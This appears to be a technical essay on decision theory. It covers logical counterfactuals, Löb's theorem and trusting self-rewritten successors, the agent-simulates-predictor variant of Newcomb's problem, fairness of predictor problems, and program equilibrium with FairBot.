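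Dropping the rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. A simple learner crosses without difficulty if it doesn't reason about proofs and starts out expecting crossing to go well.

### What would a fixed program have done otherwise?

Proof-based UDT can also go wrong without a troll when it judges a program other than itself. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low". Returning "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA can prove that the program doesn't return "Med", so it can also prove that if the program returns "Med", it gets 3. If the procedure considers "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the program's best option. If the procedure were judging its own options, it would act on a proof like this and so refute it, but this program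 returns "Low" whatever the procedure concludes.

Perhaps there is no sensible question here. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent. But people do reason about impossible suppositions, and some of the answers seem better than others. For example, mathematicians strongly suspect that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and most encryption on the internet depends on this. If there were no such problems, the encryption would fail, and that claim would still seem true after someone had proved that such problems exist. Logic alone can't explain why, because anything follows from a contradiction.

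A theory of logical counterfactuals would explain what goes wrong in the proof search, and would define what follows if a fixed program returns something it doesn't actually return. Researchers have tried several approaches, but none has produced a generally accepted theory.

One could ask what would happen if a different program replaced the agent. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right answers when the outcome depends only on the agent's action. But he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves, and replacing the agent doesn't change its copies.

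Soares and Fallenstein ask how to get from a detailed description of the world to the kind of diagram that functional decision theory uses. They mention an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Someone who is told this can easily draw the right diagram, but no one has a method for finding it from the opponent's code. Finding the diagram is even harder if the opponent has only a rough model of the agent.

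**Comparing the lengths of proofs.** One of Slepnev's readers proposed ignoring "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. Slepnev answered that someone could alter the formal system to make the other proofs longer, so any guarantee would depend on details unrelated to the decision. Scott Garrabrant later conjectured a related link between proof length and logical counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample much like the troll's world. One act pays 5, and the other pays 10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. By a similar argument to the earlier one, PA proves that the second act pays nothing. The essay argues that we should trust our intuition that this isn't what would really have happened.

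Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to logical facts, would help. Logical induction is such a theory, but agents based on it still fail the Troll Bridge problem. Benson-Tilsen had warned that in one earlier probabilistic framework, playing chicken may only raise the probability of a rejected act from zero to something infinitely small.

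The problem may still have an answer despite these failures. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the five-and-ten problem looks trivial from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the world and can imagine replacing it with another. The agent can't view itself this way. People are part of the world too, yet they reliably take the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 may reach an absurd conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand.

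Slepnev claimed success only for problems where it is easy to prove what each act leads to. He said he had no good account of other problems, including games with unequal payoffs and cases where the agent can compute more than its predictor.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Löb's theorem also limits how an agent can rewrite itself. Suppose an agent performs an act only if PA proves that the act is safe, and it wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's acts in advance, since the point of a faster successor is to find good acts that the agent wouldn't have found. So it needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe. For each act *b*, that means proving

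□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves this act is safe, then it is safe" only for acts that PA can already prove safe. An agent that relies on proofs in PA would therefore have to check each of its successor's acts itself, which defeats the purpose of delegating decisions to it. The same thing happens if the successor is an exact copy, so the agent can't even prove in general that it should leave its later decisions to its own code.

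Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. Stronger axioms only postpone it. An agent that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is sound can approve a successor that uses PA alone, but that successor then faces the same obstacle. If every agent needs stronger axioms than its successor, each successor can prove less than the agent before it.

Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. PA easily proves that a program consisting of the line `return "one-box"` will one-box, so an agent that expects Newcomb's problem can install it with complete confidence. But an agent that doesn't know which predictors it will meet needs a successor that can reason about them when they appear, and it can't prove that such a successor is trustworthy.

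## Can more computing power leave the agent worse off?

A faster successor is worth installing only if speed helps, and speed doesn't help against some predictors. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent with plenty of computing power does worse than one with little. He called it "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev published it with a formal model in *Example decision theory problem*.

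### Computing the forecast

The predictor in this version doesn't have enough computing power to run the agent. It reasons from knowing which decision theory the agent uses and roughly how powerful the agent is. The agent uses UDT, which one-boxes in the ordinary problem, and can run the predictor from start to finish.

When the agent simulates the predictor, it learns the forecast. It then gives that forecast probability 1 whichever act it considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking only the opaque one. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. On a slower computer, the same agent couldn't finish the simulation. It could still treat the forecast as depending on its own output, take only the opaque box, and get $1,000,000.

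The predictor correctly forecasts the agent's choice, and this is compatible with the agent assuming that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. If the agent makes a mistake, it is only in holding the forecast fixed when it imagines taking one box.

In Slepnev's model, the agent examines every proof up to length *M* and performs the act with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length *N*, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can then argue as follows:

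1. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds X.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. It will one-box only if it also proves that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
4. It would then have proved two different payoffs for an act that it performs, which is impossible if its proof system is consistent.

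So the agent will two-box. The predictor can finish this argument without knowing X, and X turns out to be zero.

### Exchanging the formal systems

Two cases show when an agent can avoid this trap. They involve Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation for mathematics. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA is sound.

In both cases, the agent works much like proof-based UDT, trying the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in that order. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will one-box.

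| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

For any program that provably stops within a fixed number of steps, a short proof in ZFC shows that the program returns "one-box" if and only if PA proves that it does. Both results depend on this fact. If PA proves that the program returns "one-box", then it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the program returns "one-box", PA can prove this by going through the program's run step by step.

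**When the agent uses ZFC**, its search has a fixed limit, so the fact applies to the agent. The agent can prove that it one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box only if PA proves this, so the agent can also prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It looks first for a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, but it can't find one if ZFC is consistent. If it did, it would two-box and the predictor would leave the box empty. ZFC could then prove that the payoff was only $1,000, which contradicts the first proof. So the agent one-boxes, PA can prove that it does, and the predictor fills the box.

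**When the agent uses PA**, the predictor's search has the fixed limit, and the agent can retrace all of it. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove in PA that the box is full and that two-boxing therefore pays $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too, and the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 for two-boxing. The agent two-boxes in both cases. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

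### Should the agent have trusted the predictor?

One could defend the agent that uses PA by arguing that it has no reason to trust the predictor. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't rule out that the predictor is reasoning from contradictory axioms. Two-boxing is right against a predictor whose forecasts have nothing to do with the truth. The same defence applies to Slepnev's model, where only the predictor has an axiom about the other player's consistency. A reader of Slepnev's essay called this "epistemic advantage" unfair, but added that giving the agent a matching axiom would make both systems inconsistent. Each could then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

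The defence doesn't fully explain the agent's loss. Suppose a designer gives the agent a sound theory stronger than ZFC, in which it can prove that ZFC is sound, and doesn't limit its search. If the predictor filled the box, the agent could still verify this by retracing the predictor's search. It would then prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and two-box. But the predictor fills the box only after proving in ZFC that the agent one-boxes, so ZFC would have proved something false. Since ZFC is sound, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 even though it can prove that the predictor's theory is sound.

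This agent loses the million because it can work out the forecast without reasoning from its own choice. The agent that uses ZFC can't do this, because its search is too short to retrace the predictor's. It can prove only that the forecast matches its own act.

### Demanding nine out of ten

Knowing more can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a person and a UDT agent that can fully simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't know the details of UDT, but she has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. She writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

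She couldn't safely demand all 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev (2011), but a contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* couldn't find it there and claimed to have come up with it first. The contributor also believed Drescher had distilled his version of Newcomb's problem from the game.

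This can work even if the opponent doesn't predict the person perfectly. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a choice between demanding 1 and demanding 2 when only 3 is available. If the opponent foresees a demand for 2 with probability *p* and then settles for 1, demanding 2 yields 2*p* on average. Demanding 1 yields 1 for certain, so demanding 2 is better whenever *p* is above one-half.

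Readers pointed out that the game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver puts a rock on the accelerator and the other can see it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. One reader didn't find this very mysterious, since negotiators often gain by visibly giving up options, and a person who is easy to predict has in effect done that. Another noted that a player who shows her number and leaves the room gets the same result without a predictor. These comparisons explain the person's advantage well, but they don't settle what the agent should do about it.

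The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees. Someone who knew this would also write 5, and each would get $5. But the policy earns the agent nothing if the person has already written 9, believing the agent will give in. It also earns nothing against a program whose only instruction is to write 9, where 1 is clearly the best answer. The person's number, unlike the program's, depends on what she believes about the agent. An agent that only simulates its opponent and reads off a 9 will treat both cases alike.

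Rewriting itself to demand 9 every time would help the agent only if the person learned of the rewrite or could predict it before she wrote her number. Otherwise both would write 9 and get nothing.

### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

The agent could protect itself by choosing its policy early, with a small part of its computing power, and keeping to it whatever it computes later. UDT already ignores some observations in this way. The agent would also ignore its own later calculations, because thinking for longer changes its beliefs much as an observation does.

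Suppose the agent may use 1,000 steps to choose a policy, the predictor can run a million steps, and the agent can run a billion in total. After 1,000 steps, the agent hasn't worked out the forecast, but it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the forecast will match whichever policy it picks. One-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent decides to one-box whatever it computes later. The predictor can run those 1,000 steps too, so it predicts the decision and fills the box. When the agent later computes that the box is full, it still leaves the $1,000.

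The drawback is that the agent has to rely on what it believed before it had thought much. Even with logical induction, those beliefs can be almost anything. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), Abram Demski wants a principled way to avoid these chaotic early beliefs without waiting so long that the agent learns things it would do better not to use. Richard Ngo asked in a comment why the agent couldn't let its early beliefs decide how to use its later ones.

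That seems like the right general approach, because an early policy can include an instruction to wait. It also doesn't make the agent ignore everything it computes later, which would be absurd. If someone offers a prize for correctly saying whether a long number is prime, the agent should use its billion steps to find out. But the agent now has to use its early beliefs to distinguish calculations that would help from those that would reveal a forecast, and those beliefs have to be accurate enough for it to recognise how unreliable they are. An agent that is confidently wrong after 1,000 steps will commit itself when it should have waited.

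### When to stop thinking

How long to think is itself a decision problem, because more thought usually improves the agent's policy but the predictor can follow only so much of it. Suppose the agent settles on one-boxing 60 per cent of the time if it commits after 1,000 steps, and 95 per cent if it waits until 100,000. It believes the predictor's limit is equally likely to be 10,000 steps or a million. The predictor leaves the box empty if it reaches its limit before the agent commits.

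| When the agent commits itself | Probability that it chooses one-boxing | Probability that the predictor can see this | Probability of a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| After 100,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The agent should commit early here, even though it will make a worse choice. If it were more than about 63 per cent sure that the predictor could run a million steps, it should wait.

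But to make this comparison, the agent has to estimate the predictor's limit and finish the whole calculation early enough for the predictor to follow it. Studying the predictor could improve the estimate, but if the agent studies the predictor thoroughly enough, it will learn the forecast. Checking whether each further step would do more good than harm doesn't avoid the problem, because the check also takes steps.

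A contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* had proposed a theory called UDT2, which handles the problem better than UDT 1.1, but found it less elegant than hoped. A UDT2 agent chooses among programs instead of tables of observations and acts, and it decides while choosing how long to spend on the choice. The theory therefore covers the decision about when to stop, but the agent's early beliefs still determine that decision.

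Two agents of this kind would also interfere with each other. In the number game, each would want to commit to demanding 9 before the other has thought about it. Both would therefore be under pressure to decide as early as possible, when they know least, and if both committed to 9, neither would get anything.

### Learning over repeated rounds

An agent might instead learn from experience that two-boxing is followed by empty boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so it pays unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. Even an agent with enough computing power to work out each forecast in advance can have this reason to one-box, because its choice now causally affects later forecasts.

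This works less well if both sides know which round is the last. In that round the agent has no future prediction to influence, so it will two-box. A predictor that expects the agent to repeat its previous choice will still fill the last box, but one that understands the agent's reasoning will leave it empty whatever happened before. The agent then gains nothing by one-boxing in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

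Repetition helps an agent that plans for later rounds, but it may not help one that only compares the average rewards of its acts. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove that a value-based reinforcement learner can't settle on a policy that fails Jeffrey's ratifiability test. Such a learner estimates from experience how much reward each act brings and comes to prefer the act with the highest estimate. Always one-boxing fails the test if the predictor responds to the learner's current policy, because the box is then full and taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more.

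An agent that faces the problem only once could start by thinking through smaller problems of the same kind, each with its own weak predictor, and learn that it does better when it decides early. A predictor with limited computing power might be able to follow this early part of the agent's deliberation. If the agent learns this only after the predictor has stopped following, the box will be empty and the agent can do no better than two-box.

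The agent could also learn to avoid long calculations. Suppose the predictor is always right unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computing power for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn that if it runs only programs the predictor can copy, and one-boxes, it will find the box full. It can still use its full computing power when no one is predicting it.

### Ignoring a harmful proof

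An agent might be able to find the dangerous long proof, ignore it and still one-box, because finding the proof does no harm in itself. One of Slepnev's readers asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than *N* leaves it with only $1,000. Slepnev's agent would two-box anyway, because it always performs the act with the highest payoff it has proved and has no way to stop thinking or set a result aside.

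The reader suggested letting proofs refer to their own length. The agent could then prove that acting on a long proof earns $1,000 and acting on a short one earns $1,000,000, so it would choose the short one. This captures what is wrong with the agent's behavior, but nobody in the discussion had a decision theory that would produce this reasoning automatically.

Such a theory would have to explain why the agent should disregard a valid proof. Once the agent has proved that the box is full, taking both boxes does pay $1,000 more. The agent gains by ignoring the proof only if the predictor could tell that it would do so. A rule for ignoring proofs therefore has to be simple enough for a weak predictor to recognise from the agent's code. If the agent needs a long calculation to decide which proofs to ignore, a weak predictor still can't tell what the agent will do.

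### Is the problem fair to the agent?

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* asks whether a good decision theory should handle this case at all. Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. In agent simulates predictor, the forecast may be wrong if the agent's program is too complicated. The predictor might fill the box for a simple program that one-boxes but leave it empty for a complicated program that also one-boxes.

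One reply was that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, as this one does about bargaining. The essay's author answered that life is often unfair, and that an agent can have good reason to prepare for a problem that no decision theory should have to solve. Slepnev agreed that this problem fits none of the several classes of fair problems he had defined for UDT, including single-player games and programs that use a halting oracle. He hadn't managed to define such a class for ordinary programs.

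Another contributor thought the problem becomes fair if it is repeated over many rounds and the predictor learns from all the earlier ones. The predictor will then eventually learn any steady policy, whatever code produces it. That is a reasonable defence of the repeated problem, but a single round is still unfair because the predictor has only the code to go on.

The two sides also disagreed about whether any theory could do well here without doing badly elsewhere. The contributor who proposed UDT2 thought one could, because if one theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the right theory. This argument would be convincing if the first step were always easy, but against a weak predictor, the agent must complete it quickly enough for the predictor to follow and without learning the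 forecast along the way.

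## Is there one program that does best against every predictor?

No program does best against every predictor. For any program P, there could be a predictor that leaves the opaque box empty for P and fills it for every other program. P then gets at most $1,000, while a program that differs from P only in a comment, which is text that has no effect when the program runs, gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. P could avoid this by adding a comment of its own, but someone could then design the same kind of predictor for the new version.

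Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule is silly, but its followers will do well if a predictor rewards them for following it. Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward agents for following a particular rule. It would give a follower of the alphabet rule the million too, since "one-box" comes before "two-box".

### Which problems are fair?

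Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if only the agent's behaviour in it matters. A stricter version requires that any two programs that would make the same choices in the problem get the same payoffs.

| What the predictor responds to | Example | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Yes |
| What the agent would have done on seeing something else | Counterfactual mugging | Yes |
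| What the agent would do in a different problem | $1,000,000 for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | No |
| Which decision theory the agent uses | $1,000,000 for anyone who follows EDT | No |

A predictor that relies on proofs can fail the strict test even if nobody designed it to discriminate, because two programs may act alike while only one of them is easy to prove things about. Suppose one predictor pays an agent if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that it will go left, and another pays if PA proves that it will go right. A one-line program that always goes left wins the first game, and one that always goes right wins the second. But no program whose choices depend only on what PA can prove, such as proof-based UDT, can win both games, even if it is told which one it is playing.

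The reason is that an inconsistent theory proves everything. If PA were inconsistent, the answer to every question of the form "does PA prove this?" would be yes, and the program would make the same choice in both games. It can win both only if PA proves that it goes left in one and right in the other. PA could then prove its own consistency, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent. According to a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, the difficulty disappears if the predictors use stronger axioms. A program can then go one way if its search for a proof succeeds and the other way if it fails, and the predictors can prove which will happen.

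### The anti-Newcomb problem

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a problem that passes the strict test and still defeats timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) presents the same problem for UDT and calls it the anti-Newcomb problem. The predictor runs a UDT agent on the problem and fills the opaque box if that agent one-boxes, without examining the agent making the choice.

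A UDT agent facing these boxes knows that the simulated agent will choose as it does, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because its choice has no connection with the simulation. The UDT agent can't get the extra $1,000 by two-boxing, because the simulated agent would also two-box and the opaque box would be empty. If the visible box held nearly $1,000,000, the CDT agent would get almost twice as much as the UDT agent.

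*Identity and quining in UDT* concludes that a UDT agent would rewrite itself if it could. If it turned itself into a two-boxer before the game, the predictor would still run the old UDT program, which one-boxes, and the agent would get $1,001,000. The earlier finding that UDT gives an agent no reason to rewrite itself doesn't apply here, because it relies on the assumption that policies with the same outward behaviour are worth the same. That assumption fails in this game because a UDT agent's plan to two-box changes what the simulated agent does unless the agent carries out the plan by rewriting itself.

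The rewrite helps only under fairly narrow conditions. If the simulated agent also gets the chance to rewrite itself, it will do the same, and the opaque box will be empty. If only the real agent gets the chance, and remembers it when it reaches the boxes, it can infer from that memory that it isn't the simulated agent. A UDT agent can then adopt the policy of two-boxing if it has the memory and one-boxing if it doesn't. It needs the rewrite only when it and the simulated agent would otherwise receive exactly the same input at the boxes.

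One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that a tiny difference in the agent's code, such as an extra comment, would be enough. If the predictor shows the agent the simulated code, and that code lacks the comment, the agent can tell that it is not the simulation. It can then work out that the simulated program one-boxes, and take both boxes. Another reader answered that TDT looks for anything logically equivalent to itself, so a comment shouldn't matter. Another concern was that programs which treated such differences as important might stop cooperating with one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The trick also doesn't protect the agent from every predictor, because a predictor could simulate the version with the comment instead.

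### Identifying oneself by origin

*Identity and quining in UDT* blames UDT's loss on how the agent locates itself in the world. A UDT agent treats anything that runs its code as itself, including the predictor's simulation. But whoever built the agent knows which machine it runs on, and has no reason to make it identify with a program running somewhere else. The essay proposes that the agent should identify itself by its origin. It calls the agent's maker the precursor, which may be a programmer or the agent's own earlier version. The two approaches differ in what the agent supposes when it evaluates a policy π:

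- UDT: choose the π that maximises E(U | my code computes π)
- Origin-based: choose the π that maximises E(U | my precursor produced a table of π)

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs whatever the precursor produced. A table with the entry "one-box" therefore leads to a full box, so the origin-based agent one-boxes. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor runs a UDT agent regardless of what the precursor produced, so the origin-based agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

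The origin-based agent has an anti-Newcomb problem of its own, in which the predictor simulates an origin-based agent. Both the real agent and the simulated one two-box, so the real agent gets $1,000. The essay defends this result from the precursor's point of view. The precursor knows that the simulated agent will two-box whatever program the precursor builds, so the opaque box will be empty and no program would get more than $1,000.

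A reader objected that an origin-based agent could get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 if its theory recommended one-boxing. The author takes the theory as given and asks whether a precursor would regret using it, while the reader asks which theory would earn the most if everyone who used it, including the simulated agent, got the same advice. The origin-based agent misses the $1,000,000 for much the same reason that Son-of-CDT loses to a predictor that read the old code. Unlike Son-of-CDT, it can recognise a logical link between its own precursor and another agent's, and the author says that two origin-based agents with matching precursors will cooperate.

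The proposal also has a technical difficulty, which Wei Dai raised in the discussion. An agent with more computing power than its precursor can simulate the precursor and find out what it actually produced. To consider any other policy, the agent must then suppose something it knows to be false, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. The author suggested evaluating policies with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and using the rest to search through more policies. A human precursor is even harder to handle, because no programmer can write down a formal model of herself.

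### Does UDT lose fairly?

Another reader argued that the anti-Newcomb problem isn't the same for every agent, because an agent that doesn't use TDT knows it isn't in the simulation, while a TDT agent doesn't know whether it is. This describes the TDT agent's disadvantage well, but the payoffs still depend only on which boxes an agent takes. If a problem is unfair whenever some agents know more about their situation than others, many ordinary problems are unfair too.

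Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a different remedy for a similar game, in which an FDT agent loses if it makes the same choice as a copy of itself. They would compare its result with what a CDT agent gets in a game that uses a copy of the CDT agent instead. UDT easily wins this comparison in the anti-Newcomb problem. When the predictor simulates a CDT agent, that agent two-boxes and the opaque box is empty, so a CDT agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent gets $1,000,000 in the version where the predictor simulates a UDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

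The anti-Newcomb problem supports Schwarz's complaint that the definition of fairness used to defend FDT is tailored to it. The problem is fair by that definition, and FDT loses it for the same reason UDT does. To maintain that FDT never loses a fair problem, its defenders would have to narrow the definition, and the obvious reason for doing so would be to exclude a problem that FDT loses.

In a variant from the same discussion, the predictor treats the two theories alike. It tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The box is therefore full half the time, when the predictor has simulated a TDT agent. The TDT agent one-boxes and gets $500,000 on average. The CDT agent two-boxes and averages $501,000, because it also takes the $1,000 in the other box.

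One reader replied that the CDT agent is still making a mistake. If CDT recommended one-boxing, the box would be full whichever agent the predictor simulated, and CDT agents would get $499,000 more on average. This seems right if the question is which advice a theory should give. CDT agents earn more than TDT agents only because they benefit from the TDT agent's one-boxing while contributing nothing. So an agent can do as well as its theory allows and still earn less than another agent in the same setup.

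### The diagonal problem

In a simpler game, an agent chooses left or right. The predictor runs a fixed reference program on the same problem and pays the agent $1,000 if its choice differs from the program's, and nothing if it matches. The discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT* calls this the diagonal problem. If the reference program is deterministic and plays the game itself, it gets nothing whichever side it chooses, because its choice always matches the prediction, while a program that does the opposite gets $1,000.

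The contrarian program from earlier defeats any forecast of its own choice that it can obtain. Here the predictor is the contrarian, so the reference program can't win. A rival wins by running the reference program to the end and then doing the opposite, but the reference program can't run itself to the end before it chooses. The rival wins because it has information that the reference program can't have, not because it reasons better.

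*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves something similar for a version of proof-based UDT. On any problem that is provably fair in the strict sense, this agent does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms let it prove the rival's action and payoff. In the diagonal problem, the reference program can't have such a proof if its axioms are sound, because if it proved that going right pays $1,000, it would go right and get nothing. A version of UDT with more axioms can have the proof and win, but it will lose the diagonal problem built around itself.

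### Randomising against a predictor

The reference program can protect itself by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. Suppose it goes left with probability *p*, and the predictor's run of it uses separate random bits. When it plays the game, its choice differs from the simulated one with probability

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The reference program does best when *p* is one-half, averaging $500. A rival that knows *p* does best by choosing the side the reference program is less likely to choose, and it wins with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. When *p* is one-half, the rival also averages $500, so no rival can do better than the reference program.

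*Problematic Problems for TDT* includes a game that defeats this defence by responding to the probabilities. The agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor runs a TDT agent many times, works out which box it is least likely to take, and puts $1,000,000 there. If boxes tie, the predictor uses the one with the lowest number. Some box must have a probability of 10 per cent or less, so the TDT agent can't do better than take each box equally often. The money is then in box 1, and the TDT agent gets $100,000 on average. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1, which is certain to contain the $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent would average only $1,000.

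A predictor can also punish randomising directly, as Nozick's does. Suppose the predictor in the diagonal problem pays nothing to programs that toss coins. The reference program then gets nothing whether or not it randomises, while a rival that always does the opposite of a deterministic reference program still gets $1,000.

*Identity and quining in UDT* considers a harder game, in which the predictor runs both the agent and the reference program many times and penalises the agent if their probabilities are close. Ordinary coin tosses don't help, because when the agent is the reference program, the two have the same probabilities. In the paper's solution, the precursor gives the agent a random password before the predictor copies it. All the agent's copies share the password and use it to pick their probabilities, but the predictor can't read it or give it to the reference program. If the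 password selects one of a hundred clearly different sets of probabilities, the agent will match a reference program with a different password only about once in a hundred games.

One reader objected that hiding part of the agent from the predictor defeats the purpose of the predictor. The author answered that the aim is to find a theory that does best on as wide a class of problems as possible, and that a class allowing such secrets still includes Newcomb's problem. The aim is reasonable, but it doesn't help an agent whose predictor has read its memory as well as its code.

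### Rewriting for the predictors one expects

An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has to ask which predictors it is likely to meet. Suppose it can rewrite itself once, before either of two perfect predictors reads its code. The first fills the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and the second fills it if it expects two-boxing. Let *h* be the probability that the agent will meet the first. If it can't tell them apart when it chooses, it can install a program that one-boxes, worth *h* × 1,000,000, or one that two-boxes, worth

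*h* × 1,000 + (1 − *h*) × 1,001,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000*h* = 1,001,000, or *h* = 0.5005. EDT starts to favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy reaches the same figure, because a predictor that punishes one-boxers pays the same amounts as an ordinary predictor that is always wrong.

| Program installed | *h* = 0.4 | *h* = 0.5005 | *h* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
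| Always one-box | $400,000 | $500,500 | $600,000 |
| Always two-box | $601,000 | $500,500 | $401,000 |
| One-box with the first predictor, two-box with the second | $1,000,600 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,400 |

The third program is available only if the agent will know which predictor it is facing. In that case, it is the best choice at every value of *h*, so the agent doesn't need to estimate *h*.

The threshold also depends on how much each predictor offers. If the second predictor puts only $100,000 in the box, a two-boxing program is worth *h* × 1,000 + (1 − *h*) × 101,000. One-boxing is then the better rewrite whenever *h* is above about 0.092. Even an agent that is 90 per cent sure it will meet the predictor that punishes one-boxers should turn itself into a one-boxer.

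Recognising the predictor doesn't always help. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge rewards agents for what they would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so an agent that may meet either predictor still has to weigh how likely it is to meet each one, even if it will know which one it is facing.

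## What happens when two programs read each other's code?

Suppose two agents face each other, and each has the other's source code as well as its own. Each is then a predictor for the other, because it can base its action on what it expects the other to do, and that action helps determine the other's payoff. Preston McAfee studied this situation in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for its stable outcomes.

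### Submitting a program instead of an act

A program game starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and returns an act. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

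Unlike in the ordinary game, a player who submits a different program may also change what the other side does. McAfee and Howard each used this to write a program that can safely cooperate:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
  if opponent = own source code: return "cooperate"
  else: return "defect"
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

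The weakness is that any change in the text breaks cooperation. If one player adds a comment, or writes the same program in another language, both programs defect. The players could list other acceptable programs, but they would have to reason about those programs themselves in advance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named this program CliqueBot and wanted one that could work out for itself whom to cooperate with.

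### FairBot

A program could run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA).

```
FairBot(opponent):
  if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = cooperate": return "cooperate"
  else: return "defect"
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

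Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is hard to foresee, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Andrew Critch, who later extended the result, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them got it right at first. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate using Löb's theorem, by which PA proves any statement P for which it can prove "if P is provable, then P". Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

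1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if PA proves B, then A is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can go through them too.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

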